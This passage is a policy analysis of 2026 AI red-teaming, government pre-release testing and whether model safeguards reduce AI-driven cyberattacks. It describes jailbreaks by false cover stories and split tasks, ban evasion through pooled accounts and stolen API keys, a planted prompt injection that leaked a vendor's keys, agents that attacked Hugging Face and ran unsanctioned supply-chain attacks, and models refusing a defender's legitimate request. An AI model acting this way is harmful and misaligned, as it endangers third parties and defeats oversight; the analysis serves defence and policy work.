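For some decisions, it is enough to know how models rank. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares models on how well they develop working exploits, with a 95% confidence interval for each. The two institutes could conclude that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models without knowing the full capability of any of these models. If every model gets the same tasks, budget and scaffolding, many errors shift all the scores in the same direction and leave the order unchanged.

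A test can rank models in the wrong order. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a small budget can hide much of their lead over older ones. Scaffolding that suits one developer's models may also put another's at a disadvantage. But these problems are much more likely to reverse a narrow lead than a wide one.

Short tests are also good at catching gross failures. If an attack works half the time, the chance that it fails in all ten of a tester's attempts is only about 1 in 1,000. Even a few days of testing before release can find some of the worst weaknesses, which are probably the ones attackers would find first.

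A trend can also be accurate when the individual measurements are far off. If a test underestimates every model's time horizon by half, the measured doubling time is still correct. The error from small budgets grows as models improve, which makes progress look slower than it is, so it can't explain the rapid growth that UK AISI has measured. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that evaluations can show the latest point at which someone must act. Once an agent has completed an attack on a range, the developer has reason to strengthen its safeguards, even if nobody knows how much more the agent could do.

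### Tests that support stronger claims

Testers can reduce the uncertainty by running each task more times, though not every task needs the same number of runs. UK AISI has published optstop, a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Extra runs don't show whether an attack that nobody thought to try would work, so a test of safeguards also needs a variety of methods and people.

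The report should state how much effort the testers made. "We found no universal jailbreak" could mean that one person tried for an afternoon. If the report adds that five experts spent 200 hours each, a developer can compare that effort with what it expects from attackers. The report should also state what access the testers had, such as whether they could see the classifiers' scores, since a failure despite extra access is better evidence than a failure without it.

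For capability tests, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes across a range of computing budgets instead of a single score. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a minimum. If it has levelled off, the model may have reached its limit with those tools, although better scaffolding could still raise that limit. UK AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget that can distinguish these cases, and whether testers can predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

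Someone also has to check how the agent got its result. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a success rate doesn't show how an agent solved its tasks, or whether faults in the test software affected the outcome. NIST reports that CAISI's tool for finding cheating became more reliable when it could compare the agent's work with the intended solution. Test designers could therefore share the intended solutions with trusted reviewers but hide them from the agents.

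Readers of a test report need to know who could have stopped or changed it. METR says that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it still advises against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Testers should return after release and whenever the developer makes a major change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. They should test both the product as customers use it and the model without its safeguards. They should also repeat the old attacks and bring in a new team.

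## Whether findings change what is released

When a test reveals a danger before launch, the developer can fix the fault, restrict who may use the model, delay the launch or withhold the model. Government tests have led to many fixes, but the restrictions and delays that developers have publicly explained came mainly from their own tests and judgement.

### Repairs

Developers fix much of what government testers find. OpenAI blocked CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak. Fixes are also the easiest response for developers to accept, because they can usually keep the product on sale or launch it on time.

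A developer can release a model before anyone outside the company has confirmed that a repair works. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that confirmation from UK AISI, and it released GPT-5.6 even though the institute expected to find more universal jailbreaks. No outside body had to approve either decision. Both may have been reasonable, since imperfect safeguards still stop many attackers.

### Restricted releases

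In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and withheld it from the general public. The company made that decision itself. The same month, UK AISI published results on the model that support the restriction but don't seem to have prompted it.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September but, based on its own assessment of the model, at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

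Anthropic's method is safer because a criminal without access to Mythos Preview cannot jailbreak it. Astra's restriction depends on refusals and classifiers, so a good jailbreak could give an ordinary customer abilities meant for vetted defenders. In return, many more people can use Astra for work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Restrictions also shut out some defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack, but the models refused. It then turned to an open-source Chinese model, according to Forlini.

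Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, thinks restricting legitimate customers makes matters worse, because criminals already use open-weight models that have similar capabilities and have had their safeguards removed (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). This is a good argument against restricting abilities that open-weight models already have, but a weaker one against restricting Astra's newest abilities, since open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by several months.

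### Delays

OpenAI also launched Astra later than planned. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

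On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "couldn't rule out" that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company also slowed the release to add safeguards. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. In one test, the model had found two previously unknown flaws and combined them in an attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

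It was sensible to act before the tests were conclusive, because tests rarely reveal the most a model can do. But the launch came less than four weeks after the first announcement. A spokesperson told Forlini that OpenAI had paused everything after the Hugging Face break-in and then taken extra time to make the launch safe, so the danger OpenAI found in Astra itself explains only part of the delay. The spokesperson did not mention a government test.

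UK AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold when OpenAI released Astra. More than three weeks later, UK AISI published its finding that the model had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI could still use that finding to improve its safeguards or its next model, but anyone deciding whether to buy Astra at launch didn't have it.

OpenAI has since added more formal reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes different protections for research, use by staff and public release. A model must now pass a review before moving between these stages, and the company prepares safety cases to support the decisions. The review before staff use is important because the attacks of summer 2026 took place during testing, so a review just before public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

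Anthropic has delayed a model at an even earlier stage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

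Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites an estimate from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The delay can set Anthropic back against its competitors and still have little effect on the danger, because the company's other research continues.

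### Holding a model back

In November 2026, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic describes the pause as voluntary, and Lotz's account doesn't connect it with a government test. Unlike a six-week delay, the pause depends on a result, but Anthropic decides whether the filters have improved enough. Outsiders could judge that decision more easily if the pause ended at a stated test result, such as a minimum number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

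The US Commerce Department's temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 are the clearest case of a government limiting a model's availability. The department imposed them after Amazon's researchers, not government testers, got past the model's safeguards.

The government could impose export controls again. The June 2026 executive order rules out a mandatory licence, but WSGR Data Advisor notes that it doesn't rule them out. A model that the NSA labels "covered" because of its cyber abilities becomes a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that volunteers a model for testing may therefore be helping the government build a case for restricting it.

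No developer has publicly said that it abandoned a finished model because of a government test. The nearest public case is an unreleased OpenAI model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Forlini, but did so because of an incident in its own testing, and it isn't clear that the company had planned to release the model. VandeHei claims that the administration has rejected several models but doesn't name any, so outsiders can't check the claim.

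### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing has given government teams unusually good access to models and to the design of their safeguards. A law could compel a company to provide a model and its documentation, but it would be much harder to compel engineers to say where they think the safeguards are weakest. Engineers may also be less candid with an agency that can block the launch.

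Agreements can also change faster than laws. A statute written when most people used chatbots might have covered only the model. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that any British legal duty to test would have to specify whether testers examine the model alone or an agent with tools, login details and network access. Under an agreement, the developer and the testers can decide this for each model and change it when a new product works differently.

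The two sides can also share secrets about attackers' methods and about how the models and filters work. But this is a weak argument for keeping the tests voluntary, because medicines regulators and banking supervisors handle confidential information that companies are legally required to provide.

### The case against it

In a voluntary system, the developer chooses which models to share and when, and decides alone what to do about the results. Access can also end quickly. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that UK AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By late September, reports suggested that it would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic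 had declined to submit a model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, so the companies may not have been the ones who wanted to withhold them. According to the October report, the administration had dropped the request. Voluntary access therefore depends on the developer's government as well as the developer.

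A British law might have given the companies a reason to resist the request, or at least forced the US government to negotiate with the British government. It could also have led the companies to release their models later in Britain than elsewhere. But a legal duty would have made the loss of access a public dispute between governments, which is harder to ignore than a company quietly declining to send a model.

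Critics also doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is expensive. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that developers had warned about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but failed to put them in place. Strand wants "meaningful oversight and accountability". The delays and restrictions of 2026 show that developers sometimes accept a commercial cost. But outsiders hear much more about launches that companies delayed than about warnings they dismissed.

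### The pact of September 2026

The White House responded to the summer's incidents with another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to have internal controls that keep their technology working as intended and to correct problems promptly. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, who will check that the controls work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

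That wording fits agents that attack without being told to, but it applies less clearly to an agent that breaks into a network at its user's request.

The agreement is supposed to be "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. President Trump promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would serve on it. Almost six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

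In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pact as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits, so it would profit from stricter rules on who may do them. The question is still valid, because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

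Some companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement's rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication address part of Desai's concern. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

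Evaluators embedded in a company can follow a decision for weeks and see which warnings its staff discuss, while an outside team with four days and a copy of the model can examine only the model. But all four of OpenAI's assessors are private organisations, and OpenAI could presumably end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators would be a stronger check if the developer couldn't remove them after an unwelcome finding.

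### CAISI in late 2026

With only about $10 million a year, CAISI is poorly equipped to fill these gaps. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been CAISI's acting director.

The White House is also taking a larger role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The plan is consistent with the informal reporting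 that two former officials described in November.

Supporters of moving CAISI to the White House hope that being closer to the president will bring it influence and money, though critics fear political interference. Influence could affect releases, since a company may take a warning more seriously from an official who has the president's attention. But CAISI already belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricted Claude Fable 5, so it doesn't need to move to be near someone with power over a release. The White House could also give it a larger budget without taking control of its staff.

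In August 2026, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The centre still publishes guidance and assessments of Chinese models, but the public can't learn from these whether CAISI found a danger in an American model before launch, or whether the developer changed its plans as a result.

As of 10 September, the White House had not published its framework for the NSA's testing scheme, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

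Some attack techniques should stay secret, but the public could safely know how many models the government has tested, how many it had concerns about and how often the developer delayed a launch. Without such figures, the public cannot tell whether government tests rarely change a release or do so regularly in private.

### Rules that would bind

Several existing and proposed rules would give outsiders more control. The table compares two voluntary arrangements with European law and the outline for American legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

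| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 pact | Auditors whom the companies appear free to choose | The developer |
| British voluntary testing | UK AISI, if the developer gives access | The developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | The developer before launch; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model afterwards |
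| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government |

Amodei would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This power covers internal use, so it could have applied to the models that attacked outsiders during the summer's tests.

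The outline also includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its next models. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. The waiting period is mainly meant to slow AI research, but it would also give testers more time to find faults before a model influences its successors.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also supports the plan's proposals that federal law mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that complying with it not protect a company from being sued. Liability gives developers a reason to act on a bad test result, because a court might later consider it negligent to have ignored one. But it could also discourage them from commissioning tests that might produce evidence against them, which is a good reason to make the tests compulsory.

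California's AI safety law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI may have broken this law by releasing Astra without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the complaint is right, it shows an advantage of binding rules over the September pact, because critics can ask the state to enforce a specific legal duty.

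A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise its funding, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The House science committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder for an administration to close or rename. The bill's main purpose is much narrower than Amodei's, because a permanent testing centre can still depend on developers to volunteer their models.

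In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate AI systems before release, and to require developers to secure the systems they control. Congress may be more likely to pass legislation when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, although President Trump could veto it.

The British government has neither proposed compulsory testing nor ruled it out. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July but told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. The later interruption to UK AISI's access weakens the minister's case, which relied partly on the access the institute already had.

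The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, generally calls for independent external evaluators as well, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act doesn't require official approval before launch, but it lets the European Commission demand access to a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer. Under the Act's original timetable, those powers began in August 2026.

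Any power to block a release will lead to disputes about the evidence. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that a set process can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is still immature. A law would therefore have to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. A short or badly designed test favours release if the government must prove that a model is dangerous, but favours delay if the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate. The second rule also gives the developer a reason to allow testers more time.

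## From testing to fewer attacks

Delaying or blocking a release prevents an attack only if the attacker then fails or gives up. The argument that red-teaming reduces cyberattacks made with AI agents has four premises: testers find the routes attackers would use, developers close those routes, the repairs hold, and blocked attackers have no equally good alternative.

Testers find many of the routes attackers could use, although a new team usually finds more. Developers close many of the routes that testers report, but the repairs tend to hold only against the reported jailbreak and its close variants, not against new jailbreaks. It is harder to establish whether blocked attackers have a good alternative, because that depends on what people do after a model refuses them, and testers study models. Past attacks made with released models are better evidence of what attackers do.

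### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

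Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it and using the program to get in. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than any human operator could by hand.

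The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless.

The persistence of the activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Account monitoring therefore ended the campaign, but only after the group had entered several networks. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers.

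Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic does not say which versions of Claude the group used or how they had been tested for cyber misuse. In the same month, it described government tests of its safeguards, but these mainly covered filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that red-teaming of cyber safeguards fails, and better evidence that the published tests had focused on a different danger. A team told to misuse Claude Code for a week would probably have tried cover stories and divided tasks, since both are familiar tricks.

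### The cases of 2026

Within a year, many other attackers were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises the main cyber cases.

| Attacker | Targets | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it |
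| Criminals with suspected links to the ShinyHunters collective | Many companies, including an airline, an energy company and several software providers | Searched networks, collected login details and copied data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched security products for unknown flaws, even while the operators were away |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Repeated one successful attack with small changes for each target |
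| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, mostly linked to European politics | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and helped build attack tools |

The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. One of the criminals linked to ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. In another of their attacks, a login token stolen from one developer led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

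Anthropic found that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, equipment without security updates, exposed services and phishing. Agents reduced the work these methods required, so one person could attack dozens of organisations at once. A comparison of success rates can miss this kind of uplift.

These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, and it can report only the misuse it detected. It also has no comparison group for judging how much AI helped, because nobody can rerun the same attack without the agent.

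The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. UK AISI had tested some models from these families for cyber capability, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and had published how far they got on its cyber ranges. Anthropic does not say which version was used in each case, so outsiders can't tell which of the misused models government testers had examined before release, or whether the testers had tried to break the models' cyber safeguards.

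Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. This is encouraging, but it may not mean fewer attacks. Limited access could explain the result for Mythos, and a criminal whom Fable refuses can use one of Anthropic's older Opus models. If the older model is good enough for the attack, Fable's strict filter may only have moved the misuse to that model.

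Google has also found attackers using AI for more of their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first "zero-day" exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed the second login check in a popular system administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

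Google inferred that AI was involved from the code's textbook-style explanations and invented severity score. It does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and it does not name another. Without knowing which model they used, we can't tell whether anyone had red-teamed it for this kind of misuse.

In September, Google reported that attackers had used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to run a campaign that stole thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents scanned for targets and fixed their own technical problems. They worked from a cloud system that the attackers had already broken into, so the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. But eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reports that Google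 had still not seen a fully autonomous attack outside tests. In Anthropic's cases, too, people usually chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

OpenAI's published cases are less dramatic. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly concern scams and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's, because attackers who gain no new abilities can still do far more damage by working faster. Both OpenAI reports predate the summer of 2026, when the most capable models were much better at cyberattacks.

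### Getting back to the same model

An attacker whom a developer has banned may keep using the same model through new accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found China-linked groups using or trying to use software that opens AI accounts automatically, bypasses the checks meant to stop bots, and pools many accounts behind one connection.

Other attackers steal API keys, the secret codes that identify companies as paying customers when their products connect to a commercial model. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and one group linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacker uses the model for free, and the developer's records show the activity under the victim's name.

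New accounts and stolen keys weaken bans more than they weaken classifiers. A ban applies to a single account, so an attacker can switch to another. A classifier also checks requests made with a stolen key, so the attacker still needs a jailbreak or a convincing cover story unless the key's owner has special permissions.

Some attackers already use several companies' models. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that this was becoming more common among the people it banned. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described how attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. Some of the account-pooling software that Google found combines access to Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models, which makes switching between them easy.

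Fixing one company's model may do little if attackers can switch to another. Government testers work with several developers, so they can warn all of them about a jailbreak that works on more than one model. If all the leading developers block it, an attacker has to find a different jailbreak or use a weaker model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

The weaker model will often be an open-weight one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The institute compared each open model with earlier closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, for example, came out four months after the Claude model it matched on narrow tasks, and almost seven months after the one it matched on the main range.

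Open models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the Claude models on the range, but a criminal who needs many simple tasks done may prefer the cheaper model even if the better one is available.

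The open models' safeguards hardly affected UK AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it stopped refusing when the testers tried again.

UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish its parameters by 27 July. NIST reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, had averaged 16 steps in UK AISI's earlier tests, so this result fits the estimated gap of 4 to 7 months.

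The gap was larger for developing exploits. The two institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. The best American models achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none, although its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

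How well an open-weight model works as a substitute therefore depends on the attack. Kimi K3 could be good enough for a criminal who already has a stolen password and wants to search a small, weakly defended network. Many of the attacks in Anthropic's 2026 cases began with stolen login details. A group that needs a new way to take over an up-to-date browser would lose much more by switching to an open-weight model.

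It is also harder to get help with attacks from closed models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale AI ran 1,849 human-written prompts on six models. An AI judge counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%.

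Scale, which sells red-teaming, did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the comparison. The test also used single questions, which are a better measure of a model's willingness to help than of its ability to complete an attack. Even so, the differences are large. A person blocked by one of the two strictest closed models might get help from a less strict one, and would need no special skill to ask an open-weight model instead.

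But attackers don't treat all models as equally good. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average prices on criminal markets for access to Gemini, Claude and some coding tools more than doubled in 2026. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. People would be unlikely to go to this trouble if a free model worked as well. However, we can't tell from prices how many attackers would give up if they lost access, because some buyers may only want cheap access for ordinary work, and running a large open model requires expensive hardware.

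### Estimating the attacks averted

A simple formula separates the quantities that matter:

attacks averted = share relying on the tested model × share of those blocked × share of those blocked who do not switch

Suppose criminals plan 1,000 attacks, and 600 depend on a particular model. Its safeguards block half of these, or 300. If 30% of the blocked attackers give up instead of switching, the safeguards avert 90 attacks, or 9% of the total (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). These numbers are invented, and the next table changes only the share who give up.

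| Blocked attackers who do not switch | Attacks averted out of 1,000 | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 30 | 3% |
| 30% | 90 | 9% |
| 60% | 180 | 18% |
| 90% | 270 | 27% |

The same safeguards could prevent anywhere from none to more than a quarter of all attacks. A jailbreak test can help estimate the share of attacks that safeguards block, but not how many attackers will switch. Switching here has to include opening a new account or using a stolen key, as well as moving to another model.

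The 9% is also the effect of the safeguards as a whole. Red-teaming accounts only for the blocked attacks that the safeguards would otherwise have let through. If the safeguards would have blocked 40% without red-teaming and 50% with it, red-teaming averted 1.8% of the attacks (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3), or 18 out of 1,000.

In another respect, the formula underestimates the reduction in successful attacks, because it leaves out the effect of forcing attackers to use a worse tool. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time with the tested model and 20% of the time with the substitute. Without safeguards, the 300 blocked attackers would have succeeded 120 times. With safeguards, 90 give up and the other 210 succeed 42 times with the substitute. That is 78 fewer successful attacks, only 36 of them because attackers gave up.

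The attacks averted are likely to be the less skilled ones, because a beginner with one account and a copied jailbreak is easier to stop than a state espionage group with its own servers and programmers. Less skilled attacks can still be serious, as the hacktivist's were, but a 9% fall in the number of attacks could reduce total damage by much less than 9%.

The companies' threat reports don't show how many attacks were prevented. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Some of these people may have stopped, and others may have carried on with another account or model. It is also unclear how many would have completed an attack if they hadn't been banned.

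Developers could better tell whether banned attackers have switched models by sharing information about them. If Anthropic bans a group and OpenAI sees the same group's servers or malware a week later, the group has switched. Investigators can also look for signs of a particular model in tools they recover from victims. But attackers who move to a private copy of an open-weight model would be hard to follow, and investigators could easily mistake their disappearance for an end to their attacks.

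### What delay is worth

Even if every blocked attacker eventually switches to an open model, blocking them still delays them. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose safeguards provide a five-month delay. If the number of vulnerable systems halves every two months, about 18% of them will still be vulnerable when the delay ends (0.5^(5/2)). If it halves every ten months, about 71% will be, so the same delay helps much less.

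The gap may also be shrinking, as it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI warns that its newer estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. But Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, so Kimi K3 had not caught up.

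More time helps only against weaknesses that someone will fix. A software update removes a flaw but doesn't cancel a stolen password. eSecurity Planet recommends login checks that resist phishing, regular replacement of login details and strict limits on what each account can do. These measures also work against human attackers, and organisations can start on them before a new model arrives. They have to be in place before the break-in, because an attacker who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours leaves little time to add them afterwards.

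Attackers can also use the delay to look for flaws. The Chinese-speaking group's agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, using models already on sale. Withholding a stronger model from the group would limit what it could find next, but it would still have its earlier findings.

Delaying attacks is probably a better argument for red-teaming than preventing them permanently, because it doesn't require that safeguards never fail or that attackers never switch to other tools. But someone has to repair the systems at risk in the meantime, and neither the developer nor the testers can do that alone.

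### What other defences add

Account monitoring stops some attackers who get past a model's refusals, as it did in the 2025 campaign. It also reveals methods that testers may not have tried, which developers can use to improve their classifiers and design the next round of tests. After the campaign, Anthropic added the attack pattern to its security controls and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. Monitoring can't help when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. It is also less reliable when they use stolen keys, unless the owners notice unexpected activity or charges.

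Vetted access, as with the limited release of Mythos Preview, keeps most attackers from reaching a model's most dangerous abilities. The vetted users then become targets. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. In one case, an attacker planted instructions that made a vendor's automated testing system hand over its API keys.

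The same danger applies to government testers. They often receive models with reduced safeguards, so anyone who stole their access could get more from the models than an ordinary customer can.

Early access for defenders helps even if attackers switch models, because once a software maker has used a new model to find a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, the flaw is gone. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Big Sleep, a Google agent that searches for software flaws, helped find one that attackers were about to use, and that Google was able to stop them first. This is unusually direct evidence of a prevented attack, though it came from searching software for flaws and not from red-teaming a model.

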